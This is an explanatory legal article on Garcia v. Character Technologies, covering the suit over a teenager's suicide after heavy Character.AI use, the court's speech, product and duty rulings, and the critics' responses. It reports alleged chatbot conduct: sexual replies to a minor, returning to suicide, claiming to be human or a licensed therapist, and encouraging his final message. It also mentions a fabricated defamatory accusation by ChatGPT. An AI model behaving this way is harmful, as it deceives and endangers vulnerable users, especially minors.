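# Garcia v. Character Technologies: the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III and its rulings

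## The death, the parties and the complaint

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a federal lawsuit in Florida over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando. For the last ten months of his life he used Character.AI, an app for exchanging written messages with AI-generated characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which she later dropped from the suit. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, her lawyers at Tech Justice Law describe the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree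 to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No court had by then decided whether Garcia's allegations were true.

No judge or jury ever tested the account that follows. Most of it comes from Garcia's amended complaint of November 2024, as Judge Conway summarized it in the May 2025 order, her ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). Further details come from Garcia's original complaint, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024).

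### Sewell's use of the app, as alleged

Sewell downloaded Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He tried several kinds of characters, including a teacher and a supposedly licensed therapist, but he mostly wrote to characters modeled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, above all Daenerys Targaryen. By May or June he had become withdrawn, was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the junior varsity basketball team. His school cited him six times for lateness, which Garcia attributed to lost sleep. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for old devices so he could keep using the app.

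His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist suspected social media and advised spending less time on it. Garcia's original complaint cites this assessment as evidence that some kind of addiction caused his decline. The assessment is weak evidence about Character.AI in particular, because the therapist did not know Sewell was using it. The link to the app rests more on the timing, his journal and the chats.

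In an undated journal entry, Sewell wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and that both of them became depressed when apart. Garcia alleged that he lacked the maturity to understand that the character was not real. She also alleged that several characters sent him sexual replies although he had mentioned his age in chats. After he expressed suicidal thoughts, she alleged, the app's replies kept returning to the subject. In another exchange, which Judge Conway's order quotes, he promised the Daenerys character that he would keep living, and the reply was a request that he stay loyal. Users could edit a character's replies, and some replies in the surviving transcripts are labeled "edited". Garcia acknowledged that she could not tell whether the original wording was more or less harmful.

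On February 23, 2024, after trouble at school, Setzer's parents confiscated his phone until the end of the school year. He found it on February 28 and wrote to the Daenerys character that he would come home to her, and its replies encouraged him. He died that evening, shortly after this exchange (the order misprints the year as 2025). Garcia later told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), that her lawyers had reviewed other statements he made in his last minutes. She had not seen them, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

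### How the app worked

Character.AI ran in web browsers and on phones. A large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text to produce plausible new text, generated the characters' lines. Users could choose a ready-made character, such as a celebrity, a fictional person or a job interviewer to practice with, or make their own. To make one, a user filled in a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a longer "definition", which usually contained sample dialogue. The user could then publish the character, share it by link or keep it private. Users could also write a "persona" describing themselves, and Sewell had several.

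Garcia argued that these settings gave users much less control than they appeared to. She said that creators wrote only the greeting in a character's dialogue, that the model generated everything after it, and that creators could not read other people's conversations with their characters. In one of her side's tests, the tester instructed a character never to tell a story, then asked her for one about Montana and got it immediately. The tests, which took about two hours in all, showed that the model could override a creator's instructions but not how often it did so. Who controlled the characters' words mattered legally because US law shields online services from many claims over what their users post, and Garcia pleaded that those words were the company's own content.

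Garcia objected mainly to how human the characters seemed. Their messages included stutters and sounds such as "uhm" and "heh". An ellipsis appeared before each reply, as if someone were typing, and the chat window resembled an ordinary messaging app. When users asked, many characters produced text insisting that they were real people. Garcia tied this to the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to credit conversational programs with human understanding, named after a 1960s chatbot that convinced many people it was a human psychotherapist. From late 2023 the company also gave characters voices, at first only for subscribers. The app carried a disclaimer that the characters were not real, but Garcia argued that the characters' own statements contradicted it.

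The basic app was free. A $9.99 monthly subscription added faster responses and exclusive content, and Sewell paid for it from late 2023 with a cash card meant mainly for school snacks. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, though Garcia dated the change to 17 and over to around July. She estimated that the company had about 139,000 subscribers, bringing in roughly $1.4 million a month, against running costs of $30 million. From this gap she inferred that the defendants were after users' data and the model they could train on it, rather than fees.

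### The company, its founders and Google

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a model trained on human dialogue to hold open-ended conversations. According to the amended complaint, they tried to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, while encouraging them to stay and keep developing the technology. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's text. Garcia also cited a Google research paper on LaMDA, co-written by both founders, which noted that people extend social expectations to humanlike programs even when they know the programs are not human.

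The two left in November 2021 and formed Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI on the web in September 2022. In May 2023 the company made a deal with Google Cloud for the specialized chips its model needed, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On August 2, 2024, five months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google took a non-exclusive license to the company's model, rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up its note. Press accounts of the price vary. Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024) reported that investors were bought out at a valuation of around $2.5 billion, while Michigan Public (2024) put Google's spending at nearly $3 billion and noted that Google does not own Character.AI.

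The parties dispute what the startup got from Google. Garcia alleged "on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove, that the model behind Character.AI was invented and first built at Google. She also alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules. Shazeer contradicted her in a sworn declaration of August 2025, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. He stated that the new model drew on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. He also stated that Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of the company's computing power until March 2023, that Google won the 2023 cloud contract in a competitive process, and that outside investors had put in about $43 million and then $150 million. He said he had not thought of returning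 to Google until about November 2023, and had also talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI before he returned. Shazeer was a defendant trying to leave the case when he made this declaration, and Judge Conway did not have it when she ruled in May 2025.

### The claims

Garcia filed the amended complaint within three weeks of the first, after the court asked on its own initiative for the citizenship of Google LLC, according to Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son's Suicide* (2024). Her claims arose under Florida law, so a federal court could hear them only if the two sides were citizens of different states. The table lists the main claims and the defendants named in each in the original complaint.

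| Claim | Meaning | Original targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A maker answers for harm from a defectively designed product, even if it was not careless | Character Technologies, Google |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty to take reasonable precautions and failed to take them, causing harm | Character Technologies |
| Negligence per se | Breaking a protective statute counts as negligence; here, a Florida law on the online sexual exploitation of children | Character Technologies |
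| Failure to warn | Users and parents got no adequate warning of the product's dangers | All under strict liability; Character Technologies alone under negligence |
| Deceptive trade practices | The defendants misled consumers, for instance by presenting characters as real people or as therapists | All |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct, deliberate or reckless, caused severe distress | All |
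| Unjust enrichment | The defendants kept benefits, here fees and personal data, that fairness required them to pay for | All |
| Wrongful death | The defendants' wrongful acts caused the death, which entitles the estate to damages | All |

Garcia also sought damages for the harm Sewell suffered before he died and for the loss of his companionship. Besides damages, she wanted an order requiring the company to warn parents that the app was unsuitable for minors, filter harmful content and delete models built with improperly obtained data. Google and the founders objected that the amended complaint lumped the defendants together. Judge Conway agreed that it was "not a model of clarity" but found that it gave each defendant adequate notice. She dismissed only the emotional distress claim. In July 2025 a second amended complaint added Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff.

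Character Technologies responded to the suit in a statement carried by Nukta, saying it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users". A spokesperson told Axios that the company had added numerous safety measures over the previous six months, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they write about self-harm. Six months before the suit was late April 2024, so these measures came after Sewell's death. The company also promised changes to its models for users under 18. Google denied responsibility for the app. After the May 2025 order, The Decoder reported, Google again pointed to the independence of the two companies.

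### What a motion to dismiss tests

In a motion to dismiss, the defendant asks the judge to end a suit early, usually before the parties have exchanged much evidence. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, draws reasonable inferences in her favor and decides whether her claim is plausible, meaning that the alleged facts support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. The judge does not have to accept bare legal conclusions, so a plaintiff who claims that a company was negligent has to allege what it did.

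When Judge Conway wrote that Garcia "sufficiently alleges" something, she meant that the law would allow the claim if the facts were as Garcia described them. In the unjust enrichment claim, for example, Garcia alleged that Google had received access to Sewell's data. The judge remarked that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, might show this to be untrue, but she let the claim proceed.

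Her legal conclusions also do not bind other judges, even in the same district. Federal district courts are trial courts, the lowest of the three main levels of federal courts. Those in Florida must follow the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit and the US Supreme Court, and on Florida law, which governed Garcia's claims, the Florida Supreme Court is the final authority. Other judges may adopt a district court's reasoning if they find it persuasive. Judge Conway herself relied on this distinction between binding and persuasive authority. On the speech question, she quoted another judge in her district who had refused to dismiss claims at an early stage of a different case because there was no binding authority and the persuasive authority was split.

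The defendants had no automatic right to appeal the judge's ruling immediately. The free-speech group FIRE, a critic of the decision, points out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that defendants who lose a motion to dismiss in federal court have no such right.

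## Whether the chatbot's output was protected speech

The defendants' main argument for ending the suit early was that the First Amendment barred every claim. The amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages for their words. A few kinds of speech, such as obscenity and incitement to imminent lawbreaking, are unprotected, but Character Technologies argued that its characters' messages were not among them.

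### The defense and Garcia's answer

Character Technologies moved to dismiss the case in January 2025. The company argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide (Calvert, 2025, *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*).

Courts have rejected many claims that blamed media for violence or suicide. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold broadcasters responsible for the violence of a boy who had allegedly become addicted to violent television. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a suit over a Tupac Shakur album, a federal court in Texas reasoned that if record companies had to police their recordings, they would sell only the blandest music. Federal judges also rejected claims that blamed video games,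 films and websites for a school shooting. The case with the most similar facts is probably *Watters v. TSR* (1989), in which a mother blamed the game *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide and lost.

These cases all concerned works that people had created and distributed to a general audience. The messages Sewell received did not exist until he wrote to the app, and no employee composed them. Character Technologies avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech instead of its own right to speak. Calvert points out that this meant the court did not have to decide whether the chatbot or its creators were speaking.

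In March 2025, Garcia responded that listeners' rights derive from those of a human speaker, and that no human in the case claimed the messages as their own, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). She argued that the outputs were "probabilistic computations", produced by mathematical functions that people could not fully examine, let alone control. Even if the messages were speech, she argued, they were unprotected because they were obscene and furthered harmful conduct. If they were protected, she wanted the court to apply only intermediate scrutiny, a mid-level standard that many restrictions survive.

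### Whether the company could assert its users' rights

In the May 2025 order, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida first considered whether Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Litigants usually have to assert their own rights. But under the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Kowalski v. Tesmer*, they may assert someone else's if they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders that person from protecting their own interests.

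Courts apply this test loosely to sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that prohibited selling weak beer to men under 21 and women under 18. The law discriminated against young men, but it also restricted the vendor's sales to them. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), a lecturer convicted of giving a contraceptive to an unmarried student could assert the rights of unmarried people who wanted contraceptives.

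Judge Conway treated Character Technologies like the vendor and the lecturer because Garcia was trying to restrict the company's distribution of the app to users. She relied on this analogy without analyzing the two *Kowalski* conditions separately. She also noted that courts relax the rule further when free speech is at stake.

The judge added in a footnote that the chatbot has no constitutional rights, citing an Eleventh Circuit case about a talking cat. In a brief supporting an immediate appeal, FIRE (2025) objected that no one had argued that it did.

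### Whether the output was speech

The company still had to show that what its users received was speech. It quoted an Eleventh Circuit line to the effect that speech is speech and must be analyzed as such, and called the characters' messages "pure speech". Judge Conway replied that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model.)

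The defendants had relied mostly on analogy. They compared Character.AI's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, and conversations with them to conversations with people on social media. Courts have protected both, but Judge Conway thought the defendants had not explained how Character.AI resembled them.

Judge Conway concluded from the Supreme Court's reasoning in the two leading cases that the chatbot's output had to be expressive to count as speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. It reasoned that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies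 moderate posts. The Court said that compiling other people's speech into one's own product can be expressive, but that a company gets no protection for this if it is not itself expressing anything.

Garcia went further, arguing that protected speech requires an intent to express something. She took this requirement from the test for expressive conduct, which courts use to decide whether an act such as burning a flag conveys enough of a message to deserve protection. The defendants replied that the test applies to acts, not words. Judge Conway agreed, but reasoned that if conduct must be expressive to resemble speech, then speech itself must be expressive. That inference is sound, but it doesn't show that someone who relies on ordinary sentences must prove they are expressive. One of the opinions the judge quoted says that courts have never required pure speech to convey a particular message.

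Judge Conway looked to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* to decide whether the output was expressive. Barrett wrote that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their own expressive choice. But an algorithm might instead show each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or the owners might have an AI tool remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to determine which posts are hateful. Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether a human being had made an expressive choice at all in those cases. Conway wrote that Character.AI's output seemed, at this stage, closer to the AI tool than to the algorithm that carries out its owners' choice.

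She therefore said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She left open whether it is speech, so the defendants could raise the defense again once there was evidence about how the app worked. She also did not decide whether Garcia's claims could succeed if the output were speech, and she did not discuss Section 230, the federal law on liability for users' posts.

Some accounts of the ruling did not clearly separate Garcia's argument from the judge's decision. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project wrote in their summary that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack the human intention that expression requires, but the judge had not adopted that argument. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), an Associated Press report, added the qualification "at least for now".

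### The criticisms

Critics responded within weeks, and several filed briefs urging Judge Conway to let the defendants appeal immediately. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

The simplest argument is that *Brown* had already settled the matter. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that a chatbot character communicates ideas through dialogue just as a game does. On this view, the user's part in the conversation makes no difference, since the Supreme Court had compared interactive games to choose-your-own-adventure books. FIRE adds that a *Game of Thrones* chatbot is much like interactive fan fiction or a conversation with an actor in costume. This is a good answer to the judge's question of how the app resembles a game, and the defendants could have given it in more detail. It is a weaker answer to Barrett's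 question, because game designers generally write a character's lines, or at least the rules for choosing among them, whereas nobody at Character Technologies wrote or chose the Daenerys character's replies to Sewell.

FIRE and AEI also criticize the use of Barrett's concurrence. They correctly note that she wrote only for herself, about facts that were not before the Court, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. This would be a serious objection to a ruling that the output is not speech, but it carries less weight here because the judge only declined to decide the question.

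AEI's other point about the concurrence is harder to answer. Barrett was asking whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software sorts other people's posts, but Judge Conway had just accepted that this case was about users' right to receive the output. It is unclear why the company's editorial choice would matter to that right, unless listeners have rights only when a human is speaking to them. Garcia had argued that they do not have rights otherwise, but the judge never ruled on it, which seems to be the main gap in her reasoning.

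The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. Justice William Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the recipients could assert their own rights, whatever rights the foreign senders had. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, builds a broader argument on *Lamont* and a 1976 decision protecting drug price advertisements, but he concedes that the speakers in both cases were human. The cases therefore show that listeners can have rights when the speaker has none, but not that they can have rights when there is no speaker.

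Dobson Santiago would ask instead whether the text the user received had meaning. Others think the missing speaker is decisive. *Does AI have speech rights?*, a July 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, cites a well-known 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which describes language models as stitching words together without reference to meaning. The column concludes that text without communicative intent isn't speech. But a reader can find meaning that nobody intended, and Garcia's own case depended on this. She alleged that the messages, including the request to come home, harmed Sewell partly because of what he took them to mean. It was better for her to argue that no human had said these things than that they had no meaning.

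The digital rights groups and FIRE also argue that humans do speak through a chatbot. Developers choose the training data, pay people to grade draft replies, write rules for what the model should and shouldn't produce, and give it standing instructions. The digital rights groups point out that even the creator of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, could not have known everything it would say, because its replies often quoted the user. They also cite a Supreme Court case on cable television to show that a company can have a speech interest without perfect control over the message. Users also express themselves through the chatbot, for example by asking it for a poem about trees.

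FIRE found support for this in Garcia's own complaint, which says the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the characters. That allegation helped her avoid Section 230, but it seems to conflict with her argument that humans cannot control the outputs. Both can be true, because a company can be responsible for making something without intending to express anything through it, but a later court might well ask a plaintiff to explain how the two positions fit together.

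The argument from developers' choices also has weaknesses. Those choices shape what a model tends to produce, but that doesn't establish that the company expressed itself in each reply. FIRE quotes *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Illinois that the First Amendment applied to video game algorithms because they generated words and images that their human creators intended. Whether Character Technologies intended the replies Sewell received was a question of fact, and the company presumably would not have wanted to say that it did. FIRE also concedes in a footnote that the defendants had raised only the rights of users, so Judge Conway can hardly be faulted for not accepting an argument based on developers' rights.

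Finally, FIRE asks whether the government could forbid chatbots to criticize officials if AI output is not speech, and how people could sue over defamatory AI output, as several already had. In one of those suits, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, applying the usual rules of defamation, some of which come from the First Amendment. As Dobson Santiago notes, that court treated the output as capable of defaming someone but never addressed whether it was speech. The worry about censorship is more serious, although it assumes that courts must protect either all AI output or none. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the First Amendment may cover algorithmic speech without covering every output.

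Even those who think the output is speech disagree about how much First Amendment protection would limit liability. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation took no position on who should win, and wrote that chatbots could still give rise to liability if their output were protected. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicts that protection would defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. Under Dobson Santiago's middle view, courts would apply First Amendment scrutiny to claims about what a chatbot said but not to claims about how the company designed it.

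### The attempt to appeal

Character Technologies and Google both asked to appeal before the case went further. A federal statute allows such an interlocutory appeal if the ruling involves a controlling question of law, the answer is open to real disagreement, and an immediate appeal could end the case sooner. The trial judge has to certify the question, and the appeals court then decides whether to take it. Two technology industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google's request.

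FIRE argued that whether a model's output is speech is a pure question of law, and that either answer would end or narrow the case. It also warned that early rulings on new technology tend to last. Its example was *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court decision that read Section 230 broadly. Hundreds of courts later adopted that reading.

Garcia's side replied that the speech questions might be controversial and important, but that answering them would do little to advance the litigation, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025).

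Mealey's' *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reports that Judge Conway denied four requests to file outside briefs, saying they were unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal. Soon afterward she refused to allow the appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she refused because the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and because that court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations, which is not the purpose of this kind of appeal.

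The second reason fits her original ruling. If protection depends on how much human choice goes into a character's replies, an appeals court would have needed facts that nobody had yet established. The reason is less convincing if users have a right to receive the output regardless of who or what produced it, because that is much closer to the pure question of law FIRE described.

### Later cases

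The January 2026 settlement ended any chance of an appellate ruling in Garcia's case. In July 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review wrote that courts had still given no definitive guidance on whether AI output is speech.

The following month, a judge ruled on the kind of algorithm Barrett had asked about. TikTok, Meta and YouTube had asked to block parts of a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors, and Davila (2026) refused in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told the companies that predictive algorithms that show users "interesting" content are not protected speech. The decision is of limited help with chatbots because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot generates new text. A judge could accept this ruling and still find that a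 chatbot's messages are speech.

The question could come up more directly in suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A California state court in San Francisco is handling about a dozen of them together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a motion describing eight of these suits. Five of the eight are over deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old.

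In another suit, before a federal court in Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025 plan the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what he was planning. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her response that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Judge Conway's ruling does not bind that court, but any appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, which she had declined to ask about the issue.

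## Whether the app was a product and its maker owed a duty of care

The court had set aside the free-speech defense for the time being, but Garcia still needed claims that Florida law recognizes. Her two main claims were strict product liability, which applies only to products, and negligence, which applies only to someone who owes a duty of care. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that it had no duty to prevent a user's suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the May order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Conway let both claims proceed but accepted part of the company's reasoning on each.

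### Products and ideas

Whether the app was a product mattered because, under strict liability, Garcia would not have had to prove that the company was careless. She would still have had to show that a design defect caused Sewell's death.

Florida has no ready definition of a product. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court adopted strict liability from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The Restatement's examples of products are physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The next edition defines a product as tangible personal property, but also covers things like electricity that people distribute and use in a similar way. The Florida Supreme Court has extended strict liability so that injured bystanders can sue and companies that lease out goods can be sued, but those cases did not concern whether something intangible can be a product.

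Courts elsewhere have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product for this purpose, because the harm came from its ideas. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), which concerned a school shooting, a federal appeals court distinguished the physical container, which can be a product, from what it communicates.

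One reason for the refusal is that strict liability would make publishers liable for harm caused by ideas even if they had taken every care. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The appeals court ruled for the publisher, reasoning that such liability could deter people from sharing ideas. But it thought aeronautical charts were more like a compass than a book, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

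Apps are hard to classify because they are tools that also carry ideas. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook more like a service than a product, without considering whether individual features, such as its recommendation algorithms, might be products. That year, a federal court in California held that some allegedly defective features of social media platforms were comparable to physical goods. Garcia favored the second approach. She conceded that Character.AI resembled a service in some ways but called the company's argument "all or nothing".

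### The Lyft and Grindr cases

Judge Conway also looked at individual features, relying mainly on two Florida cases. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who alleged that Lyft's app was defective and had distracted the driver. A state trial court held that the app was a product for that claim because it arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea in it.

In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff sued the maker of a dating app over the company's own choices, such as not using age detection and showing the nearest users first, rather than over what users wrote to each other. A federal magistrate judge recommended treating the app as a product.

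Neither case is strong authority. *Brookes* was only a trial court ruling. The *Grindr* recommendation never became a ruling because the parties ended the suit before the district judge adopted it, as Judge Conway acknowledged in a footnote. *Brookes* was also an easier case, since an app can distract a driver whatever is on the screen. *Grindr* is closer, but there the company designed the app and other people wrote the messages. Character Technologies designed its app and its software also wrote the messages, so the court could not separate design from content by asking who wrote them.

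Judge Conway noted that Garcia complained about both the app's design and its conversations. She reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

### Sorting the allegations

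The judge treated the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content. The design issues, in her view, were the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She did not explain how to classify harder examples.

The missing age check is the easiest fault to classify as part of the app, because Garcia could describe it without quoting any messages. It is harder to connect to Sewell's death, because he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so a check that enforced that rating would have let him in. Garcia would have needed to argue for a higher age limit or a safer version for minors. A reporting tool is also part of the app whatever the characters' messages contain, but it helps only if someone uses it. Sewell was attached to the character he would have had to report, and his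 parents, according to Garcia, did not know what the app was really like.

The lack of a filter is less clearly a design issue. A filter is a tool, but deciding what it should block requires judging words.

The human mannerisms are the hardest to classify because most of them are generated text. The ellipsis that appears before a reply is part of the interface, and the company could remove it without changing the text of any conversation. An "uhm" or a stutter is part of the generated text, and in a novel it would be part of the characterization. A character's claim to be a real person is a false statement, which seems to belong among the "expressions within the app".

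In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between app defects and expression "illusory". In his view, nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that design is part of the developer's expression, and that intangible things are never products. He objects that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring such checks online.

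That last objection weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Such requirements are therefore not always unconstitutional, although the ruling concerned sexual material and not chatbots in general.

Goldman's first objection is too broad as stated, because discussing faulty brakes also requires discussing what a car does. It is more persuasive against Judge Conway's reasoning about cause. If a claim concerns design whenever a design choice made the harmful content possible, then a claim about any message qualifies, because the company's choices in building the model made every message possible. The violent game in *Wilson* would also have been a product, and the exception for ideas and expressions would have almost no effect.

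One reply is that a design claim concerns how the system tends to behave with all its users, and that individual messages are only evidence of that tendency. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, similarly describes the ruling as extending a "function-focused, design-centric analysis" from social media to stand-alone AI systems. This view would explain why human mannerisms count as design, because Character.AI tended to imitate people before Sewell wrote to it. But the judge did not go that far. A tendency to send minors sexual replies, or to keep returning to suicide, is just as general, yet she treated those complaints as being about content.

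Under a narrower test, a court would consider what the company would have to change. The company could raise the age limit, remove the ellipsis or display a permanent notice that the character is software, all without favoring some ideas over others. A rule that characters must never discuss suicide, however, would regulate content. A character's claim to be human would be a borderline case, but it resembles a misleading label, which the law can restrict more easily than it can a story.

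The distinction between the app's design and its content would have mattered greatly at trial, because Garcia's strongest evidence, Setzer's last exchange with the Daenerys character, was content. Judge Conway did not decide whether a jury could hear it as evidence of how a design defect caused the death.

### The duty of care

Garcia's negligence claim did not depend on the app being a product, but she had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty. In Florida, people ordinarily have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide. They can acquire one by taking custody and control of the person, as a hospital does when it confines a patient. A Florida appeals court has said that the hospital's duty rests solely on the confinement and on its ability to supervise, monitor and restrain the patient.

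Character Technologies argued that it had no such special relationship with Sewell. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody or control of him, but argued that the company's control of the app, which she said targeted minors, was enough. Judge Conway replied that Garcia had cited no authority for this.

The judge instead found a duty under Florida's zone of risk test. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a man was injured when his trenching machine struck an underground electric cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". A later Florida decision adds that the defendant must also be in a position to control the risk.

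Judge Conway found that Garcia's allegations met both conditions. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, and by releasing it they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. They therefore had a duty to reduce the risk or to make sure others had sufficient protection from it.

The judge did not explain how this fits with the rule on suicide. Courts in the earlier cases asked about custody, which they would not have needed to do if a foreseeable risk were enough. The best explanation is probably that failing to rescue someone is different from creating the danger. A person who learns that a neighbor is suicidal has created no risk, whereas Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had built and released the app that endangered her son. A higher court might still have asked whether a test about "harming others" covers a person who harms himself.

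The alleged warnings were also rather general. Several of the passages Judge Conway cited describe Google employees' concern that people would read too much meaning into a model's text, which is a much broader concern than the risk of suicide. The warnings may still be enough to establish a duty, because *McCain* requires only that the broad kind of danger be foreseeable at that stage and treats the foreseeability of the particular injury as a matter of causation.

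The case therefore did not recognize a special relationship between a chatbot provider and its users. Garcia argued for something close to one, but Judge Conway found no support for it, without ruling out that one could exist. A hospital has such a relationship with a patient, whom it has to look after and may have to watch or restrain. The duty the judge found comes from releasing something risky to the public, so it mainly concerns precautions such as testing, warnings and protections for minors. It might also require a company to respond when a user writes about suicide, but she did not decide which precautions were reasonable.

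### The other claims and causation

All but one of the other claims survived, in some cases because neither side had argued the central question properly.

The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's technology or routinely read warnings. Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring such allegations. She found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. Goldman questions whether a parent who did not use the app would have seen a warning on it.

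The negligence per se claim rested on a Florida law against intentionally simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. The judge allowed the claim to proceed because both sides had offered only bare assertions about whether the messages counted as simulated sexual activity. She did not discuss whether the defendants had the intent the law requires, which Goldman sees as another serious problem.

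The deceptive practices claim survived because Garcia identified characters that insisted they were real people and alleged that Sewell believed them. She also objected to characters presented as therapists, but never specifically alleged that Sewell thought they were licensed. Goldman regards the characters' claims to be real people or therapists as part of the entertainment, not marketing.

Garcia based her unjust enrichment claim on Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. Sewell had received access to the app in return, but the judge was not prepared to call that adequate compensation. The claim against Google survived only because Google allegedly had access to Sewell's data, since access to models trained on user data would have been too indirect a benefit. Goldman objects that courts do not normally ask whether a bargain was a good one, and that almost every business keeps its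 users' data.

Judge Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress without permission to amend. She wrote that under Florida law, conduct outrageous enough for this claim typically involves offensive physical contact, but all of Sewell's interactions took place through electronic devices. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present for it.

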